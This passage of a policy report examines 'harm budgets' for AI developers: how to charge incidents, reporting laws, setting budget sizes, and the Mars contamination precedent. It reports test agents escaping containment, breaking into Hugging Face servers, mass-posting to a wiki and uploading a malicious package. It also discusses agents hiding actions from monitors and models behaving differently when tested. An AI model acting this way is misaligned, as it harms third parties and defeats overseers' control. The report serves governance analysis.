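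Banerjee and Raju warn that a system can meet this condition even when one part exceeds its budget. Suppose the budgets are 3 units for data, 2 for hardware and 5 for models, and the estimated risks are 5, 1 and 3. The system passes because its total risk is 9 out of 10, but its data risk is 2 units over budget. Unused budget for hardware and models covers the excess. CENTRY therefore also aims to keep each part within its own budget.

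The software can't observe these three risks and has to infer them from behaviour. A harmful answer might come from bad training data, a badly designed model or both, and Banerjee and Raju accept that it may be impossible to tell which from behaviour alone. Their mathematical guarantees depend on well-calibrated estimates and an effective way to intervene. The budgets limit the risk at each moment and don't add up past risk, so they work more like risk thresholds than a harm budget.

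### What companies have deployed

The irreversibility budget, Chen's tolls and CENTRY are research proposals. The budgets that companies offer for AI agents mostly count things that are easier to measure, such as failures, money or blocked actions.

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a free toolkit for managing agents that includes error budgets. Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft specification, sets a default window of 30 days and alerts for operators when the burn rate reaches 2 and again at 10. Outcomes such as an agent failing a task count against the budget. When the budget runs out, the default response is only an alert, though operators can choose to slow the agent down, isolate it or stop new deployments. Microsoft's *Agent SRE* package was still in public preview in September 2026.

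Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, would strengthen the budget by reducing an agent's autonomy as it makes bad decisions. They report running mechanisms like those in their framework in large companies. But all 35 of the publicly documented AI agent deployments they scored fell into the lowest band for governance maturity. Companies don't publish all their controls, so their actual governance may be somewhat better.

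Spending limits are closer to the irreversibility budget because they can block an action in advance. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes how a developer can set a budget for an agent's payment session. Once the agent reaches it, Amazon's system denies further payments. The limit counts dollars spent, so a refundable hotel booking uses as much of it as an equal payment to a fraudster.

In a survey by the technology site VentureBeat, 21% of enterprises could not stop runaway spending by agents in real time, as Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets but notes that nobody has published a representative census of deployed agents, so it is hard to say how common budget limits or overruns are.

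Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an allowance for blocked actions. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each block counts the same, whether the agent was about to delete one file or a whole database. User approval may also be the weaker safeguard. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%.

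## What should be charged to a deployment budget

Before a developer can keep a harm budget, somebody has to decide which events reduce it and by how much. A company that runs purchasing agents can charge its budget order by order. This is harder for a frontier developer, because its models do thousands of different things for millions of people, and much of the harm happens where the developer can't see it.

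### Four candidate charges

The simplest option is to charge observed harm. The developer subtracts stolen money, injuries or damaged systems from its budget once somebody has established that its model was involved. Victims often notice such harm and can quantify it. But the developer keeps more of its budget if nobody traces the harm to its model, so it has a reason not to investigate.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either through luck or because the last safeguard held. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. But someone has to judge how close each one came to causing harm. Near misses are also easier to hide than harms, because there is no victim to complain and often only the developer knows they happened.

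A rule violation occurs when a model does something its developer has forbidden, whether or not harm follows. Good logs make violations easy to count, but the count may be a poor measure of danger, and a developer could lower it by writing looser rules. The count also depends on what is treated as one violation. On September 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The charge would be 17,000 if each post were a violation, one if the whole episode were, and close to zero if the budget covered only harm.

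The last candidate is estimated risk, which the developer subtracts from the budget before a release or a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimating the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such estimates leave out any harm that nobody thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

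| Charge | Can the developer measure it? | What does it reward hiding? | Does it work for rare disasters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | Often, if victims notice | The link between the harm and the model | No |
| Near misses | Partly, with judgement | The whole event | As a warning |
| Rule violations | Yes, with clear rules and full logs | The violation | As a warning |
| Estimated risk | No, only estimate it | Evidence that the estimate is too low | Yes, if the estimate is high enough |

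### When the first disaster exceeds the budget

Suppose a developer has a harm budget of $100 million a year, charged only for harm that actually occurs. In February, criminals use the developer's model to shut down a power grid, causing $1 billion of damage. Nothing had gone wrong in January, so none of the budget had been spent and no rule required the developer to stop before the attack. The damage was ten times the annual budget.

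Under this kind of budget, the developer can continue as long as any allowance remains. The total harm can therefore reach almost:

budget + largest possible single harm

Here that is $1.1 billion. Cutting the budget to $1 million would lower the total only to about $1 billion, because the second term doesn't change. Raising the budget to $2 billion would let the developer continue after the first disaster. To guarantee that harm stayed within $100 million, the developer would have to stop whenever a single event could exceed the remaining budget, so it could never start deploying.

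Charging for estimated risk means deducting each release's expected harm from the budget before any disaster happens. If each release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, its expected harm is $10 million, so a budget of $100 million a year allows ten releases. Assuming the releases are independent, there is still a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster that year. The budget limits only how often disasters happen on average, and only if the 1% estimate is right.

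It therefore makes sense to charge for estimated risk when a single event could do great harm, and for observed harm when harms are small and frequent. Near misses and rule violations are most useful for correcting the risk estimates. If a developer assumed that one test in 1,000 would escape its controls, and two of the first 50 did, it should charge far more for the next test.

### Three cases from 2026

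#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet, but they got online and searched other companies' systems for solutions. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

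The first charge would have come at a different time under each charging rule. The dates come from Axios and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Charging rule | First charge | What the charge would be for |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | Before the tests | Running capable models with reduced safeguards |
| Rule violations | Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
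| Near misses | June 27 | An alert led staff to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network |
| Observed harm | July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

A halt on June 27 would have come two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, on July 11. But a near-miss charge might not have caused a halt. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, and the same people might have given the alert a small charge. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule applies to each alert separately, without a running total.

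It is also unclear how much to charge for observed harm. Nobody died, and there is no standard measure of the harm done by copying a repository. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A budget that covers only harm to outsiders would not include this, although it may have been the more dangerous event.

A charge for estimated risk could have been large. After the incident, OpenAI measured how likely a model was to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce that likelihood more than a hundredfold. If a test with those protections were charged 1 unit, the same test without them should have been charged over 100. But OpenAI did not have this measurement when it ran the tests.

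Several parties contributed to the break-in. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and previously unknown flaws in software from two companies. If OpenAI's budget were charged only for its share of the blame, the rest of the harm would go uncounted, because Hugging Face has no harm budget. It is simpler to charge all of the harm to OpenAI, which chose to run the tests and could have stopped them.

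OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a prototype "not intended for release". A budget that covered only released models would leave out the damage it did to Hugging Face, even though a released model could have done the same damage. Internal tests may also have weaker safeguards than public products. Charging for tests might discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, but charging only for the risk that a test escapes containment, and not for what it finds, would avoid most of this problem. Developers could then lower the charge by isolating their tests better.

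#### Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing, as Axios notes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

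These charges would count against Anthropic because it set up the tests. The amount would be the same whether a person's mistake or the model's recklessness was more to blame. If the four cases were charged as rule violations, they would use at least four units of the budget.

Charging for estimated risk works badly here. An assessor who believed the tests were cut off from the internet would have put the risk to outsiders near zero, but the misconfiguration had left the tests connected. A developer could charge the risk it missed to its current budget as soon as it discovers the mistake, much as nuclear inspectors penalise a plant that undercounts its risk.

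#### Criminals with open models or resold access

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

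When access is resold, the developer still runs the model, so it can search its records for the attack, close the accounts and charge the loss to its budget. It is also the only party that can cut off the resellers, which is a reason to charge the loss to its budget even though it might object that it was their victim.

Open models run on other people's computers, so the developer may never learn of an attack, and investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. Even a correct charge after an attack would come too late to affect the copies already downloaded. On the day of release, the developer would therefore have to charge its estimate of all future harm to the budget. If later attacks did more harm than estimated, the charge for the developer's next model could be raised.

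### Accounting problems

#### Harm that would have happened anyway

The National Cyber Security Centre also said that the attacks it saw were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Suppose a gang breaks into 30 companies using an AI model and would have broken into 20 without it. Charging the developer for all 30 would include 20 break-ins that would have happened anyway. Charging for only the extra 10 seems fairer, but nobody can observe how many break-ins would have happened without the model, and the developer has an incentive to overstate that number.

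A second difficulty arises when two developers offer equally good models. If one had been unavailable, the gang would have used the other, so neither model made a difference by itself. Both charges would be zero, although the two models together caused ten break-ins.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025), excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. This exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't settle the case of an agent that carries out an attack itself. The law also excludes harm of any kind when a model was combined with other software and "did not materially contribute" to the harm.

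#### Benefits as an offset

A developer might ask for credit when its models prevent harm, for instance by finding security flaws before criminals do. If a model causes 10 break-ins and prevents 50, there are 40 fewer break-ins overall, and halting it would make things worse.

Credits for benefits are a problem because they make the net charge depend on the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 units, causes 500 units of harm and claims 450 units of benefit. Its net charge is 50, which is within the budget. If the claim is 20% too high, the true benefit is 375 and the net harm is 125, which is over the budget. The developer also has far more reason to collect evidence of benefits than of harms.

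Credits for benefits also hide who was harmed, since the people whose accounts criminals emptied are usually not the people whose software became safer. Benefits matter when a regulator decides how large the budget should be, so crediting them again later would count them twice. The exception is when the developer repairs the same loss. If it recovers a victim's money, it should be charged only for the remaining loss, as in the irreversibility budget.

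#### Harms with no common unit

A single budget for every kind of harm needs a rate for converting one kind into another. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent would value each person harmed at $20 million and count a serious injury the same as a death. Legislators almost certainly didn't intend either.

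The alternative is to keep a separate budget for each kind of harm. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow a charge to have separate entries for money, data loss, service availability and legal exposure when these have no common unit. A release would go ahead only if every budget had enough left. This avoids setting a price on a life, and it prevents a developer from using unspent allowance for financial losses to offset injuries. However, one small budget can halt all releases, so whoever sets the budget sizes still has to compare the harms, but does so less openly.

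Some harms would not be charged to any budget. Critics of SB 53 told the Californian news site CalMatters (2025) that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage. A developer that had to reduce the harms covered by the definition might put less effort into reducing the others.

#### Late discovery

Suppose a developer with a rolling 30-day budget discovers on August 20 that its model caused a loss on July 11. If it dates the charge to July 11, the loss falls outside the window and uses none of the current budget. The developer should therefore date the charge to the day of discovery. It could still get around that rule by postponing an investigation until the budget had room, so it might have to date the charge to the day it first had good reason to suspect a problem.

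For the Hugging Face break-in, the possible dates are weeks apart. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20, but it already had the June 27 alert and the observations from late May.

#### Harm spread over many users

If a model's bad advice costs 100 million people $1 each, the total loss is $100 million, but hardly any of them will report it. A budget charged only for reported harm would miss nearly all of that loss.

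Developers can look for such harm themselves. OpenAI describes using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that a person's mood got worse. The models then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change.

A developer could turn this kind of search into a charge by sampling. If it checked 10,000 random conversations out of a billion and found three that harmed the user, it would estimate 300,000 harmful conversations in total. With only three cases, the true number could plausibly be between about 60,000 and 880,000, so the developer would need to take a larger sample or set the charge near the top of that range.

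### What the law would supply

A regulator that wanted to run a harm budget would need data on incidents. SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The amended New York law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition as SB 53, with four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
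- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
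| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 |

New York's deadline suits a budget better. It is shorter, and it starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

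The definitions are too narrow to cover most of what should be charged to the budget. The first and third categories require a death or an injury. A catastrophic risk has to involve a single incident, so ten separate attacks that each cause $200 million of damage would not meet the $1 billion threshold, even though they total $2 billion. Of the near misses and violations discussed above, only those in the fourth category count.

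It isn't clear that the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. It killed nobody and there is no sign that it cost $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived the company and whether a test of hacking ability was "designed to elicit" the hacking of a third party. European rules have a similar gap. The EU code that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the posts on the German wiki fit neither category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

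The reports would also lack a figure to subtract from the budget. California's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but AGORA's text of the law doesn't require an estimate of the damage. The question about internal use is helpful because SB 53 covers incidents that happen during evaluation, even though it doesn't count evaluation as deployment.

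For estimated risk, the most useful provision may be the one that requires large developers in both states to send regulators summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A regulator could in principle add up the risk estimates if developers expressed them as probabilities or expected losses. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the yearly reports will be anonymous, so outsiders couldn't check any one developer's budget.

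### Why better detection looks worse

Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year. The first has good monitoring and finds 80, while the second finds 20. If each has a budget of 50 incidents and only detected incidents are charged to it, the developer with better monitoring has to stop while the other can continue.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the pressure on a company that counts its own incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Anthropic's assessment covered four incidents. These figures don't show that OpenAI's models are 20 times worse, because the companies may have defined incidents differently or put different effort into finding them. OpenAI complains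 that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, while the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Both complaints could be justified, since a company that expects its records to be used against it has a reason to withhold them.

One remedy is to charge more for incidents that the developer didn't report. Suppose a reported incident costs 1 unit, and an unreported one costs m units if outsiders find it, which happens with probability q. Hiding an incident then has an expected cost of q × m, so reporting is cheaper when:

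m > 1 ÷ q

If outsiders find one hidden incident in ten, the charge for an unreported incident must be more than ten times the normal one to deter hiding. Outsiders do find some, such as the wiki posts that researchers uncovered. The higher charge has to apply even if the developer didn't know about the incident, because otherwise developers could avoid it by not looking. This is harsh on a company that made an honest effort and missed something, since a single discovery could use up much of its budget.

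SB 53 already works partly this way. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but the law sets no penalty for the incident itself. California is suing OpenAI under a different law, which allows penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, less than the maximum for a single unreported critical incident under SB 53.

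Another remedy is to correct for the incidents each developer misses. An outside team could secretly stage 50 violations inside each company's systems. If the careful developer's monitors catch 40, its detection rate is 80%, and its 80 recorded incidents imply a true total of about 100. If the careless developer's monitors catch 10, its rate is 20%, and its 20 recorded incidents also imply about 100. Both are then charged the same amount, so the careful developer is no longer penalized for better monitoring. The correction works only if real incidents are about as easy to catch as staged ones, and agents that hide their actions may be much harder to catch.

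Outside investigators could also check a developer's account of what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents, which could take weeks or months. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster on July 19. If investigators are to decide what a developer owes, someone other than the developer should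 choose the period they examine.

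## How to set the size of a budget, and what Mars missions showed

Someone has to decide how large a developer's harm budget should be. Regulators in other industries have set limits on harm for decades, but their figures for similar accidents can differ by a factor of 100,000. The closest precedent for a budget covering a whole programme comes from space research. In 1969 an international committee agreed on a total acceptable chance of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth. It dropped the approach in 1984, after estimates of one number in the calculation had varied by a factor of ten billion.

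### Ways to choose a number

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung reviewed limits in several industries and found that regulators seemed to have mostly taken them from other industries or countries. Perhaps as a result, many regulators use the same limit on one person's risk of death, one in a million per year.

That figure could mean far more deaths from AI than from a chemical plant. If a plant has 5,000 neighbours, each with a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by it each year, it would kill one of them every 200 years on average. If AI exposed all eight billion people to the same risk, it would kill an average of 8,000 a year.

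Limits on accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office accepts a chance of one in 100 billion. Anyone who copies one of these limits for AI has to decide which industry AI resembles.

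Some regulators have looked instead at risks that people accept in daily life, such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from the trip, while a patient whose hospital closes after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used AI.

#### Costs and benefits

Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Shipping regulators did so by working out how much benefit an industry should provide for each death it risks. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefit by company revenue. If airlines earned $5 billion for every death they caused, a shipping sector with annual revenue of $50 billion would be allowed ten deaths a year.

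Koessler and colleagues note that revenue is a poor measure for AI because it leaves out benefits such as scientific advances. A budget based on revenue would also grow whenever a developer's sales rose, even if the public gained nothing. Comparing the harm with the shadow price (the benefit of one more unit of budget) avoids this problem, but someone has to measure benefits and harms in the same unit.

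Many industries use two limits on risk. Above the upper one, the activity can't go ahead. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A harm budget could work similarly, with a fixed total and a duty to avoid any harm the developer can easily avoid. Without that duty, a developer well within its allowance would have little reason to improve.

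#### Expert and public judgement

All of these methods require judgement, so it matters who does the judging. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should set the tolerable risk through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single plane.

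Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and then state how much risk they will tolerate. As an illustration, they give a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. At that limit, the chance of this happening at least once in ten years would be about 65%, if each year's risk is independent.

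#### Working down from a total

A regulator can also set a total for a whole programme and divide it among the occasions that will use it. The total depends on which dangers it covers. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The overall allowance hardly changed, but a launch with more risk from debris can now make up for it with less risk from toxic gas.

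A budget might count marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds compared with a baseline such as the models already available. The total then also depends on whether the baseline moves. Suppose each of ten releases adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack. If the baseline moves up after every release, each one appears to add only 0.1 points, even though together they have added a full point measured from a fixed starting date.

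### Why a risk threshold should inform decisions

Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 about limits on single decisions, but much of their case also applies to budgets. A limit on risk directly addresses the harm the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold can stop a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. A company that measures the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit can also spend its safety money where it prevents the most harm.

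Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. The limit also leaves the company free to choose its safety measures, so regulators don't lock in methods that may soon be outdated.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the criminals and terrorists who might use them. A fixed limit also gives companies a stronger reason to produce low estimates, and a number can make a convenient guess look scientific. One remedy is to ask separate experts about separate steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, so that each expert has less influence over the final figure.

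Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. When an estimate exceeds the threshold, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for further tests by outsiders. This caution applies even more to a harm budget, because its exhaustion rule takes effect automatically. The rule will block releases that should go ahead if the estimates are ten times too high, and allow releases that should be blocked if they are ten times too low.

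### What Europe and the developers call acceptable

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to set criteria for what risk they will accept, and to use those criteria to decide whether to continue developing, sell or use a model (Commitment 4, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the code's working groups.

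The EU's Code of Practice doesn't set a maximum level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose the level themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release. The levels must be measurable, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. But they refer to capabilities, so a developer can comply without giving an acceptable probability of harm.

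Developers' own frameworks don't give one either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them and found that none stated a tolerance in terms of both probability and severity, and none explained how the company had chosen its tolerance. Some companies have since revised their frameworks.

Several companies did describe the harm they wanted to prevent. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI used much lower figures of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Meta listed specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

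A framework that describes a harm sets no limit unless it also states the acceptable probability of that harm. Two companies could use the same words to describe $1 billion in damage, even if one would accept a 5% chance of causing it each year and the other only a one-in-a-million chance.

Anthropic has moved further from a fixed limit. In May 2025, it promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no number. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to do this regardless of what its competitors did. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic sets out its case for continuing in regular Risk Reports. If that case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, its board and a separate trust must also approve the report. The main sections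 of the policy give no acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

### The Mars budget

If microbes from Earth grew on Mars, scientists might never be sure whether the planet had life of its own. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, began setting limits on this risk in 1964. According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), the chance that a lander carried even one living organism had to be below one in 10,000. For an unsterilised spacecraft meant only to fly past or orbit, the chance of an accidental crash could be no more than three in 100,000.

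These were risk thresholds, because each spacecraft faced the same test regardless of how many had flown before. In 1969 COSPAR added a budget, which capped the total chance of contaminating a planet at one in 1,000 over the whole "period of biological exploration", and gave each spacefaring nation a share. This period, the budget's window, was meant to last until scientists had finished looking for life. COSPAR put it at 20 years, from 1968 to 1988.

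To work out what one mission could use, planners needed to guess how many there would be. In 1965 Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman had assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. If all 90 missions had equal shares, each would get:

0.001 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.000011, or about one in 90,000

Another study, from 1967, projected 64 flights by 2000, which would raise the average share per flight to one in 64,000.

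#### Calculating a mission's charge

The charge for a mission was its probability of contamination, P_c. In the National Research Council's version, it is the product of six factors:

P_c = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × P_g

- N₀ is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
- R is the fraction left after sterilisation.
- P_S is the chance that an organism survives the journey.
- P_I is the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface.
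- P_R is the chance that the organism escapes from the spacecraft.
- P_g is the chance that it then grows on Mars.

Strictly, the product is an expected number of organisms that grow, but this is almost the same as the probability when it is small.

NASA's Viking landers were allowed up to 300,000 bacterial spores each before sterilisation, and heating reduced that number 10,000-fold, to 30. The lander is certain to reach the surface, so if one spore in ten survives the journey and one in ten of those escapes, an average of 0.3 living spores get out. To stay within a share of one in 90,000, the chance of growth must be no more than one in 27,000. Without the heating, 3,000 living spores would get out, and the limit would be one in 270 million.

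So whether the lander needs heating depends on P_g, which nobody knew. Engineers could estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, and the chance of escape from models of the spacecraft. Counting the organisms was harder, since growing samples in a laboratory can miss as many as 99% of the microbes. That would make the count wrong by a factor of 100, but estimates of P_g between 1964 and 1978 differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude. A mission that used its entire share under the highest estimate would have used one ten-billionth of it under the lowest.

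#### From probabilities to categories

After the Viking missions, NASA asked the National Research Council for better values of P_g. The Council's 1978 report put it at less than 10^-10 for the surface outside the polar regions, 10^-8 for the subsurface there, and 10^-7 for the polar caps. The unheated lander in the example would use less than 3% of its share on the surface outside the polar regions, but 27 times its share at the polar caps.

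The committee had reached these values subjectively. It said it recommended the lowest one reluctantly, only because COSPAR's policy required a number. Scientists argued over the values, and no Mars mission flew under rules based on them.

In 1984 COSPAR replaced the probability calculation with categories, at NASA's suggestion. A mission's category depends on its destination and what it will do there. In the version the National Research Council describes, missions to Venus or the Moon need no precautions, while Mars orbiters have a limit on their chance of crashing and landers have a limit on the number of microbes they carry. That limit is stricter for landers that will look for living organisms or visit places where microbes from Earth might grow.

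This resembles the way most AI developers use capability thresholds. A space agency can check whether a lander meets the limit on microbes without estimating P_g. However, there is no longer a running total across missions. The fortieth lander must meet the same rule as the first, and the remaining time limits restart with each mission.

The categories still rely on a guess about growth, but they make it harder to see. As the National Research Council points out, setting both a maximum chance of contamination and a permitted number of microbes implies an assumption about P_g. In the example, allowing the unheated lander to fly within its share means assuming that P_g is below one in 270 million.

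### How much a clean record proves

A developer might hope to avoid guesses like these by testing its system many times. Suppose n independent tests produce no harmful event. If the chance of harm in each test is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Therefore:

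p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, meaning that if p were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no events.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed without an event | How long that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per release | 3,000 | 250 years at twelve releases a year |
| One in a million per test | 3 million | 35 days at one test a second |
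| One in a billion per interaction | 3 billion | Three days at a billion interactions a day |
| One in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion | 342 years with 1,000 planes flying non-stop |

A developer that has made twelve releases without a severe event can conclude only that the chance per release is below about 22%. (The approximation 3 ÷ n gives 25% because it is less accurate when n is small.) With one event in n trials, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials.

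The rule also holds only if the developer notices every harm. If the developer detects only one harm in ten, the upper limit is ten times higher, and ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take 30 days of interactions instead of three.

Making the tests independent is harder. Three million versions of the same harmful request are closer to one test than to three million, and they don't show how the model would respond to a trick invented later. The tests must also resemble real use. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If so, a clean record could mean only that the model detected the tests and behaved differently during them.

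Measuring the probability of a rare disaster directly would take far too many trials, so someone has to break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each one, as the Mars planners did.

### How rough AI risk estimates are

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Their formula, like the one for Mars, is a product:

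expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had AI that could solve certain tasks from two tests of hacking ability. The chance of success was itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack.

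Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed their disagreements and gave new estimates. Language models playing the part of experts produced estimates for all nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the models' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts' estimates. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

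Such differences grow when the factors are multiplied together. If each of the three were 70% lower, the expected damage would fall by a factor of 37. In the study, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the models' estimates.

For AI systems available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the language models' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower than those for attacks without AI. The narrower ranges excluded some very large losses, which lowered the average. The study did not account for any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

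#### Comparing the two errors

A tenfold disagreement is far smaller than the disagreement over P_g, but it comes from a single scenario in a field where criminals have been active for years. Even there, records are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. Agreement among experts wouldn't prove much either, because they could all be far from the true value, as Murray and colleagues note.

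There is much less evidence for estimating the risk of a biological attack with AI's help, or of an AI system escaping human control. Those estimates probably have more in common with P_g. Unlike P_g, they may also go out of date, because attackers change their methods and developers release new models, whereas conditions on Mars stayed much the same while scientists argued about them.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, respond by asking assessors for a range instead of a precise probability. A range might span one order of magnitude, such as from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. This is more honest about the assessors' uncertainty, but a budget still needs a figure to subtract.

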